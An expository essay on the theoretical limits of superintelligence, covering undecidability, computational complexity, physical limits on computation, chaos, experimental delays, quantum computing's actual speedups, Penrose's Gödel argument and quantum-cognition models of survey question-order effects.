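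Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program stops on a given input. We could then use H to build a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and it stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H is supposed to do. The proof assumes nothing about how fast or clever H is, so it applies to every superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer.

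Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits proof in a similar way. As Ganguly (2025) states it in *Dual Computational Horizons*, no consistent system capable of arithmetic can be complete. The halting problem shows why. If a reliable list of axioms settled whether each program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through all the proofs one by one until it reached the answer.

These results rule out a single method that always works, but they still leave a mind a great deal of freedom. It could correctly say whether a program stops for every program that anyone cares about, and say "I don't know" about the rest. It could add new axioms when its existing ones could not settle a question. It could also find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that long.

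The remaining way to escape these limits is hypercomputation, which means computing what no Turing machine can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this would require new physics, because quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything and a Turing machine can simulate any quantum system, however slowly. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate, but most physicists and computer scientists don't expect such an exception.

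The halting problem also limits how well minds can judge other minds. Fox discusses a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can decide, for every machine, whether that machine is intelligent. According to the theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Behaviour here means what a program outputs for each input, regardless of how it computes that output.

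Suppose P is any program and M is a program that we agree is intelligent. We can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like M. The new program is intelligent if P stops and useless if it doesn't, so a perfect test for intelligence would solve the halting problem.

Fox thinks Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion is flawed, because intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well as behaviour. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, he says, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent. In the argument above, P might run for a billion years before stopping, and a program that slow would hardly count as intelligent even if it then behaved like M. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on speed. Fox concludes that, without a more complete definition of intelligence, nobody has proved that it is undecidable.

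The objection to the published argument is correct, but a small change repairs the argument for many definitions of intelligence. The new program answers like the intelligent machine M from the start, while running one more step of the program P in the background with each question. It always answers quickly, but if P ever stops, it answers nonsense from then on, so it stays intelligent forever only if P never stops. If an intelligent machine has to be able to answer any number of questions well, and a slight delay doesn't disqualify it, then intelligence is undecidable even though speed counts. If a machine only has to answer a fixed list of questions within a time limit, we can decide whether it is intelligent by asking it those questions.

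In either case, the result concerns only a test that works on every possible program. A superintelligence could still recognise intelligence in most of the programs it encountered, and it could design a successor that it could prove things about.

### Complexity

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them in theory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no further input has 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same sequence of states forever. We could therefore find out whether it halts by running it for about 10^301 steps.

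The same number appears in ordinary planning. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, with rules about which combinations are allowed. There are about 10^301 ways to make the decisions, and the obvious method is to check them all. Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Even if each check took only one operation, a one-kilogram computer at that limit would need about 2 × 10^250 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

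More hardware does little to extend an exhaustive search. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since it began. As a rough estimate, 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter, computing at the physical limit for the age of the universe, could perform around 10^121 operations. That is enough to check every case for about 400 two-valued variables. Each extra variable doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only twenty more.

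But people solve problems with thousands of variables every day without checking every case. Suppose each rule requires either an odd or an even number of the variables in some group to be "yes". The rules are then equations, and the elimination method taught in school can solve for all 1,000 variables in around a billion steps. Even without this pattern, one decision often forces many others, and one rule can exclude many cases at once. If a rule requires A or B to be "yes", we can discard every case in which both are "no", which is a quarter of all 10^301. Programs that check computer chip designs use this kind of reasoning to handle millions of variables.

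A nearly right answer is often good enough. Suppose each rule in a problem requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and each of those conditions depends on a different true-or-false variable. Setting every variable by coin toss will satisfy seven-eighths of the rules on average, because a rule fails only when all three of its conditions fail. Genewein and colleagues point out that most complexity limits concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do far better. They add that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, even in chess, and that progress has come from cleverer search.

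We would expect a superintelligence to be good at finding structure that others have missed, but that skill doesn't help when there is no structure to find. If someone chooses a 256-bit key by tossing coins and uses it in a well-designed cipher, then as far as anyone knows, even the cleverest possible mind could do little better than guess.

The qualifier "as far as anyone knows" is needed because complexity is the least secure of the limits. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Researchers have also relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It applies to problems like the one above, where every rule offers three conditions. Under this hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to find out whether all the rules can be satisfied grows exponentially with the number of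 variables.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the model's method counts exactly the settings that satisfy all the rules, in less than exponential time. The proof has passed a check in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the check covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

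If the proof holds up, hard searches become easier, but how much easier is unclear because "less than exponential" covers a wide range. If the number of steps were 2 to the power of the square root of n, a search over 1,000 variables would take about three billion steps, which a laptop could do in seconds. If it were 2 to the power of n divided by the base-2 logarithm of n, the search would take about 10^30 steps. Neither is polynomial, so the question of whether P equals NP would remain open. Even so, the supposed limit on every mind may have applied only to the methods people had thought of.

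### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Lloyd's figure comes from quantum mechanics, which sets a minimum time for any physical system to change from one state to a distinguishable one. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can make at most 2E/πħ such changes a second. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not change the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

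To reach this limit, a computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd says its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees, or a small piece of the Big Bang. He also gives a lower estimate for a computer that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and leaves the matter intact. A kilogram has about 10^25 nuclei, and if each performed 10^15 operations a second, the computer could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

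Landauer's principle sets a lower limit on the heat released by erasing information. For one bit at temperature T, the limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The underlying laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Many basic operations erase information. For example, AND gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so when it gives 0, we can no longer tell which of the other three combinations went in.

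Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that it could run backwards, which lose no information and so need not release any heat. The heat from correcting errors is harder to avoid, because the computer has to erase the wrong bit. Lloyd calculates that his billion-degree machine would overheat if it made more than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the sun.

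The speed of light limits what sort of mind a very large computer could have. Even in Lloyd's one-litre machine, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crosses it, so most of the machine's parts would have to work without waiting for the others. The delay grows with size, and a mind as wide as the Earth's orbit would need nearly 17 minutes to send a message across itself. Such a mind might work more like a civilisation of separate minds than a single thinker.

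These limits are far above what the human brain does. If we take Bostrom's counts of neurons and synapses and suppose that each synapse passes on 100 signals a second, the brain handles about 5 × 10^16 signals a second. Lloyd's estimate of how many logical operations a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform each second is about 10^23 times as high. A signal at a synapse isn't the same as a logical operation, but even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of a billion, Lloyd's figure would still be about 10^14 times as high.

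### Chaos

Some limits on prediction are much closer. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes worthless. If δ is the initial error and Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Ganguly treats this as a limit on any algorithm that has to work from measurements of finite precision.

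The range of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. If errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. To extend it by a year, they would have to be about 10^55 times as precise. The limit is even tighter in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

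More thinking can't make up for the missing precision, and there is a limit to how precisely the state of a physical system can be known. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and they argue that this can make the motion of visible objects unpredictable surprisingly soon. Unlike the limit on searches, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about algorithms.

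How much chaos limits prediction depends on the system. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Averages may also be predictable when details are not. For example, forecasters can say that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

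A mind can also control some things it can't predict. If you balance a broom on your palm and hold your hand still, you can't tell which way the broom will fall, but you can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and making small corrections. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying under *superintelligence is not omniscience*, similarly argues that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. For example, a city with a good sea wall doesn't need to know the date of the next great storm.

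### Waiting for experiments

A mind may also have to wait for information. If a drug has side effects that appear only after ten years, it may take ten years to find out about them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on these grounds that intelligence does not simply scale with computing power. More computation helps greatly with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. For societies, markets and ecosystems, extra reasoning brings diminishing returns, and useful data come only from acting in the world. Genewein and colleagues likewise count time among the limits on a superintelligence, because experiments on organisms or economies that nobody can simulate accurately enough have to run in real time.

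One way around this is to choose experiments more carefully. Instead of testing a million parts one at a time to find the one that is faulty, an engineer could test half of them together, then half of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, and would find it in at most twenty tests. No mind, however intelligent, could guarantee finding it in fewer, because nineteen yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

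Simulation can replace some experiments as well. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins that might each have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. It can do this only because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out. We can read this as evidence for either side, since a good enough mind may find a great deal in existing data that others have missed, but somebody had to collect the data first.

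A superintelligence could also run thousands of experiments at once and spend no time deciding what to do next. Removing the human thinking from a project with one month of experiments and eleven months of thinking would make it twelve times as fast, but a project with eleven months of experiments and one of thinking would become only about 9 per cent faster. The argument that experiments would limit a superintelligence's speed is therefore strong for the slow parts of medicine and the social sciences and weaker for engineering that can use good simulations. It has almost no force in mathematics.

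### How much room there is above us

These limits don't rule out superintelligence, because the word describes a comparison with human beings, who are subject to every one of them too. Genewein and colleagues set the demanding standard that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Those experts couldn't solve the halting problem or predict the weather a year ahead either, so a machine could beat them without doing anything that logic or physics forbids. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", but also that AI is unlikely to level off near human ability.

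Heninger and Johnson use the limits to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans in virtually all domains. The LessWrong commenter rightly objects that this is a different question from omniscience. We can judge how much room a limit leaves for improvement only if we know how close to it we are. An attentive child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could play better. Everyone is also at the limit in calling fair coin tosses. But there is no sign that people are near any limit in mathematics or the design of machines.

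So we have to estimate the room for improvement over human minds separately for each domain, and the theorems are of limited help. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits doesn't make it easy to say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Neither the halting problem nor Lloyd's figures rules out either achievement, so we would have to study ageing and brains to find out.

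## What a quantum computer could add to a mind

In the simplest physical sense, a mind would be quantum if it ran on a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of things such as atoms, photons or tiny circuits. Small quantum computers already exist. Large ones could solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. Some writers expect much more, often because describing a quantum computer's memory takes an enormous list of numbers.

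### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. A qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 therefore has a 36 per cent chance of giving 0 and a 64 per cent chance of giving 1. Measurement also erases the original amplitudes. After a result of 0, the qubit's amplitudes are 1 and 0.

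Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so two amplitudes can cancel. Grabowska and Gunia at one point call the amplitudes probabilities, which obscures this difference. One common operation turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into one with amplitudes 0.71 and 0.71, and a qubit that is definitely 1 into one with amplitudes 0.71 and −0.71. If we apply it to a 0 and measure, the result is as random as a fair coin toss. If we apply it twice before measuring, the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, and the two contributions to the amplitude for 0 add up to 1. The qubit is then certain to be 0 again, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first.

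The mathematician Peter Shor uses a similar example with two qubits in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. The example shows how a superposition differs from not knowing whether a bit is 0 or 1. The amplitudes 0.71 and 0.71 give the same even odds as 0.71 and −0.71 if we measure immediately. But if we apply the operation first, one state always gives 0 and the other always gives 1.

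### Many amplitudes, few answers

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each additional qubit doubles the number. So n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, and 1,000 qubits have about 10^301. This looks like room to store far more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe.

But measuring 1,000 qubits produces only 1,000 zeros and ones. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no other measurement can extract more information. According to the lecture notes *Quantum Information Theory* (2023), his result means that n qubits can't transmit more than n bits of ordinary information. *Quantum Information Processing* (2020) describes a sender, Alice, who prepares one qubit for a receiver, Bob. He can learn at most one bit, however many states she chooses from, because he can't read the amplitudes.

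A bent coin has the same feature. Its exact chance of landing heads might take a hundred decimal places to write down, yet one toss gives only heads or tails. We can toss the coin again, but measuring a qubit destroys its original state, and quantum theory rules out copying an unknown state beforehand.

This also explains why a quantum computer can't find the answer to a problem simply by trying every possibility at once, as is popularly believed. It can start with a superposition of all possible inputs and turn it into one in which each input is paired with its output, but a measurement then gives a single random input and its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) reports how the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky applied this to searches. If only one setting of 1,000 yes-or-no variables satisfies all the rules, the chance of reading out that setting is one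 in 10^301, which is no better than guessing.

Deutsch believes that a quantum computer performs all those calculations, each in a different universe. The physicist Andrew Steane argues that it performs fewer and cleverer calculations than an ordinary computer. On either view, the user gets only n bits, so a useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, or nearly cancel, before the measurement.

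### Factoring large numbers

Shor found a way to do this for factoring, the problem of splitting a number into primes. His method relies on a pattern in remainders. To factor 21, for example, we can take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. The results are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six numbers repeat forever. Half of this period is 3, and 2^3 is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, and the largest factors they share with 21 are 7 and 3, which are the primes we wanted. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case we try another.)

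For a number with hundreds of digits, the sequence is far too long to write out. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into superposition, each with its remainder. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then combines the amplitudes so that they nearly cancel except at certain values. An ordinary computer can quickly work out the period from these values. Holevo's bound doesn't prevent this, because the period is a single, fairly short number that describes the whole sequence.

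The number of steps Shor's algorithm needs to factor a number grows only polynomially with the number of digits, much more slowly than in the best known methods for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could therefore break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't also factor quickly. According to *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), even a general proof that quantum computers are more powerful than ordinary ones with access to random numbers would settle another famous open problem, so we shouldn't expect one soon.

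### Searching without clues

Most problems a mind has to solve are unlike factoring. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, the computer scientist Lov Grover (1996) described a smaller speedup that applies much more widely. His example is finding a particular person's number in a phone directory whose names are in random order. With N entries, an ordinary search takes N/2 lookups on average, while Grover's takes about √N.

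The method begins by giving every entry the same amplitude. In each round, the computer flips the sign of the amplitude of the entry that meets the condition, then reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude that was a certain amount below the average ends up the same amount above it.

With four entries, each amplitude starts at 0.5. Flipping the sign of the right entry's amplitude makes it −0.5, which lowers the average to 0.25. Reflecting each amplitude about 0.25 turns the 0.5s into 0 and the −0.5 into 1, so a measurement after one round is certain to give the right entry. A second round would reduce the chance to one in four, so the computer has to stop at the right moment.

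*On Grover's Search Algorithm from a Quantum Information Geometry Viewpoint* (2011) gives the number of rounds needed for larger searches as about (π/4)√N. For the 1,000 yes-or-no variables, this means about 2.6 × 10^150 rounds instead of 10^301 checks. Even if a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's physical limit could complete each round in a single operation, it would need about 5 × 10^99 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If all the matter in the universe had worked as one quantum computer since the beginning, it could have searched about 800 variables with this method, instead of about 400 without it.

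The saving matters more for codebreaking. A quantum mind could use Grover's algorithm to find a 256-bit key in about 2.7 × 10^38 rounds, far fewer than an ordinary mind would probably need by guessing. At a billion rounds a second, the search would still take nearly 10^22 years, and doubling the length of the key would offset the speedup.

Grover cites a proof that any quantum algorithm for searching without clues needs a number of steps proportional to √N, and *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* shows that his own algorithm can't be improved at all. This proof assumes that quantum states change in an exactly linear way, which means that each part of a superposition changes as it would alone and the results add up. This is part of standard quantum theory, and no experiment has contradicted it.

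Real problems usually offer clues, and the proof doesn't cover those. *Is Quantum Search Practical?* points out that Grover's algorithm has to compete with ordinary methods that exploit a problem's structure. Researchers have looked hard for quantum algorithms that exploit structure in the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly. *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) reports that they have found no efficient ones. Most theorists believe that none exist, but no one has proved it. If OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis holds up, an ordinary computer would even beat Grover's algorithm on large enough problems of the kind it covers, because Grover's running time, about √(2^n), still grows exponentially.

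### Why the halting problem remains

A quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. The survey *Quantum Computation* explains that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by writing down all the amplitudes, updating them after each operation and working out the probability of every result. The list has about 10^15 entries for 50 qubits, and for 300 it has more entries than the visible universe has atoms, but a Turing machine has as much tape as it needs. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, so no quantum computer can solve it either, because a Turing machine could simulate that quantum computer.

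The simulation doesn't need that much tape. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed that the computer can add up the contributions to each amplitude one at a time and reuse the same space, though this takes an enormous amount of time. So the patient clerk who could run any ordinary program by hand could also run a quantum one, with a manageable pile of paper and some coin tosses to imitate the measurements. Quantum computers therefore differ from ordinary ones only in the time and memory they need to compute something.

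Some researchers have nevertheless proposed quantum hypercomputers. One idea is that an amplitude can have infinitely many decimal places, so a single qubit could store the answers to infinitely many halting questions. But nobody could prepare a qubit with infinite precision, and Holevo's bound would prevent anyone from reading the answers.

The physicist Tien Kieu made a more concrete proposal for finding out whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. His method would encode the equation in a physical system so that its lowest-energy state reveals the answer. It would start the system in a lowest-energy state that is easy to prepare, then change the conditions slowly enough for the system to stay in the lowest state throughout. The safe speed depends on the gap between the two lowest energies, and if we can't calculate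 that speed for every equation, we don't know when to trust the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics have called the proposal unphysical. Grabowska and Gunia report a broader complaint from the logician Martin Davis, that claims of hypercomputation usually assume something infinite, such as infinite memory or perfectly precise measurement.

### From quantum computing to superintelligence

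Grabowska and Gunia consider three ways in which quantum computers might lead to superintelligence: by hypercomputation, by speeding up the algorithms that AI already uses, and by producing a mind that depends on quantum effects, as human minds do on some theories. They find no good evidence for any of the three.

They are right about hypercomputation, but it matters less than they think. They say that a singularity through quantum computing seems to require crossing the limits of both computability and efficient computation. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require this. A mind could greatly outperform us in virtually all domains while computing only what a Turing machine can compute, just as a great mathematician outperforms a poor one without solving the halting problem. If a quantum computer made a mind a thousand times better at designing drugs, that improvement would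 matter even though a clerk could in principle have done the same work over many billions of years.

The mistake comes partly from treating "unsolvable" and "too slow" as the same thing. Grabowska and Gunia write that before Shor's algorithm no machine could factor in finite time, but an ordinary computer can factor any number in finite time by trying every possible divisor. They also describe quantum supremacy as solving problems once considered unsolvable. Researchers normally use the term when a quantum computer does a task, useful or not, that ordinary computers can't do in any reasonable time. Google claimed to have done this in 2019, but by 2022 other researchers had found an algorithm for ordinary computers that did the same task better than Google's machine.

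The case against quantum computing must therefore rest on how much the speed-ups would help. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, Grabowska and Gunia cite studies in which quantum methods cut the number of steps an agent needs to reach a decision to roughly its square root. They also cite the physicist Vedran Dunjko and colleagues, who point out that the agent still has to wait for its surroundings to respond. If a robot takes a second to attempt a step and a millisecond to choose the next one, instant choices would save it only about 0.1 per cent of its time. The objection is weaker for an agent that practises in a simulation, because a faster computer could speed up the simulation too.

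Hardware overhead can also cancel out a square-root improvement. Qubits lose their quantum properties when they interact with their surroundings, a process called decoherence, so engineers plan to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Grabowska and Gunia cite forecasts of at least 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one. If one round of Grover's algorithm, including this error correction, took a million times as long as one check on an ordinary computer, the quantum computer would be slower for any search of fewer than about 2.5 trillion items.

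Machine learning poses a further difficulty because its data are usually non-quantum. A quantum computer learning from a billion photographs would first have to read them, and superposition would not remove that work. Some promised advantages have also turned out to be smaller than they looked. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that recommends films and other products, and it removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum algorithm.

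Quantum hardware is improving. In December 2024, Google reported a chip that roughly halved a logical qubit's error rate each time the team encoded it in the next larger group of physical qubits. But as of 2026, LIMSWiki's *Quantum computing* still describes demonstrations of quantum advantage as scientific milestones, not as evidence that useful applications are near. Grabowska and Gunia's picture of AI as a collection of specialised programs is already outdated, since a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. This supports their conclusion, because these models run on ordinary chips.

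The best case for a large benefit is simulating nature. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, and the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1982 that ordinary computers could simulate them only inefficiently. A superintelligence with a good quantum simulator might discover catalysts or superconductors that it would otherwise have to find in a laboratory. Grabowska and Gunia reply that nothing suggests that solving quantum problems alone would lead to a singularity. That is probably true, but quantum computers could still help as telescopes do, by giving a mind better information about some things without changing how it reasons about them.

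Some of the writers Grabowska and Gunia respond to made only modest claims about quantum computing. Bostrom mentioned it briefly in 1998 but based his forecast on how soon ordinary supercomputers would match the brain. By Grabowska and Gunia's own account, Ben Goertzel (2013) expected the singularity to involve many technologies, including quantum computing, which is compatible with nearly everything they say. Their arguments apply more directly to the view that a quantum mind could emerge with a quantum computer as its medium. They cite Mikki (2023) and Penrose for this view, but Penrose's own argument fits it poorly.

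### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding can't be the work of any computer program. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program, F, generates exactly the mathematical statements that human mathematicians could ever establish.
2. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such program, a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F never generates it.
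3. Mathematicians can see that their methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths. So F never generates a falsehood.
4. If F generated G, then G would be false. So F never generates G, and G is therefore true.
5. Mathematicians have now established G, which F never generates. This contradicts the supposition, so there is no such program.

The usual objection is to the third step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it in 1960 against an earlier argument of this kind. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can generally prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. If F were a program with billions of lines that described everything mathematicians can do, they might have no way to find out. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for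 arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

People also seem to have blind spots like F's. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude that the rest of us have a power of thought that he lacks.

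In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose replied that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and his argument concerns what they could establish beyond doubt. He also gave a version in which nobody has to inspect F and judge it consistent. If I am F, then because I trust my own methods, I must accept that F is sound, and that it stays sound when the assumption that I am F is added to it. I can then see that the Gödel statement for this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system includes everything I can work out on the supposition that I am F, and it can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the supposition leads to a contradiction and I am not F.

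David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the claim that I know I am sound, and has nothing to do with computers. The sentence "I will never establish this sentence" leads to a similar contradiction. If I know that I establish only truths, I can reason that I will never establish this sentence, because doing so would make it false. But that means the sentence is true, and I have just established it. This happens whether I am a computer, a person or an angel. We should conclude that no reasoner like us can have the certainty about its own soundness that Penrose's argument requires.

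Even if the argument did work, it wouldn't favour quantum computers. A Turing machine can simulate them, so, like laptops, they can't go beyond computation. Penrose recognises this and looks to a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet found. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that the brain uses quantum-gravity effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Critics doubt that quantum states could last in a warm, wet brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would vanish within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything relevant to thought.

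Grabowska and Gunia also cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that people are no better than we would expect at tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring. This is weaker evidence than it seems. People are also very bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, which ordinary computers do instantly, but few conclude from this that the brain doesn't work by ordinary computation.

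If Penrose were right, human beings could already do something that no computer can, and a superintelligence running on any computer, quantum or not, would lack that ability. To match us, its designers would have to build it from whatever physics our brains use. It might then go further than we do, but non-computable thought wouldn't set it apart from us. It would also still have limits. If a machine could solve the halting problem for every Turing machine, we could repeat Turing's proof to show that it couldn't solve the halting problem for machines like itself.

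## Quantum probability, superposition and logic as descriptions of thought

A mind that runs on an ordinary chip could still think in a quantum-like way. Psychologists use quantum probability to predict how people answer questions, some AI researchers describe a chatbot as a superposition of characters, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics requires a new logic. None of these ideas depends on a quantum computer, so we can't judge from the limits of quantum computers whether such a mind would differ from ours.

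### Answers as projections

The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Emmanuel Pothos and the mathematician Andrei Khrennikov are leading figures in quantum cognition, the field that develops quantum-like models of judgement. The review article *Quantum Cognition* stresses that these models require no assumptions about how neurons work.

In ordinary probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities, and "A and B" is the overlap of two sets, which is the same in either order. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) instead represents answers as directions in a space and a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1. The probability that the person answers yes is the squared length of the arrow's perpendicular projection onto the line for yes. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the line for the chosen answer, with its length restored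 to 1, and the next question starts from there.

Suppose the arrow starts at 0°, "yes to A" lies at 30° and "yes to B" lies at 60°. The probability of yes to A is the square of the cosine of 30°, or 0.75. That answer moves the arrow to 30°, which is 30° from yes to B, so the probability of yes to B is also 0.75. The probability of yes to A and then yes to B is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If B comes first, the arrow starts 60° from yes to B, so the probability of that answer is only 0.25. Yes to A then has a probability of 0.75, so the probability of both is about 0.19.

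Answering a question changes the state that the next answer comes from, so the example does not depend on the person having forgotten or misheard anything. Questions like A and B are "incompatible", which implies, according to *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, that a person who is certain about one must be uncertain about the other.

Order effects alone are weak evidence for the model. Pollsters have known about them for decades, and a classical theorist can use one set of probabilities for "A was first" and another for "B was first". Wang and Busemeyer reply that this only redescribes the data. Their model predicts, with no adjustable numbers, that the proportion of people who say yes to one question and no to the other will be the same whichever question comes first. They call this the QQ equality (for "quantum question").

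In the example, the second answer differs from the first with a probability of 0.25 in either order, because the lines for A and B are always 30° apart. The general proof is short. Write P for the projection onto "yes to A" and Q for the projection onto "yes to B", so that 1 − P and 1 − Q are the projections for no. Projecting twice onto the same line changes nothing, so PP = P. When A comes first, the probability of different answers depends on the arrow and on this combination:

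P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same when B comes first. This holds for any number of dimensions and any starting arrow.

### What the surveys found

In September 1997, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans, in separate questions, whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. Clinton's rating was 50 per cent when his question came first and 57 per cent when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68 to 60 per cent. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 49 per cent said yes to both with Clinton first, compared with 56 per cent with Gore first. The share who said no to both was 29 per cent with Clinton first and 21 per cent with Gore first. The share who gave different answers for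 the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 per cent with Clinton first and 22.5 per cent with Gore first.

Wang and Busemeyer also found a poll that violated the equality. In 1999, Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When Rose came first, 34 per cent of people gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19 per cent when Jackson came first. The interviewers told people about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The equality applies only if nothing except answering the first question changes a person's state before the second, so Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model should fail here. This defence is fair, but it would be more convincing if they had predicted the failure before Gallup ran the poll.

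In 2014, Wang, Solloway and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They examined 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. Four of the surveys were Gallup polls, which they chose because earlier researchers had found order effects in them. The other 66 were all the Pew surveys from the previous decade that varied the order of two questions.

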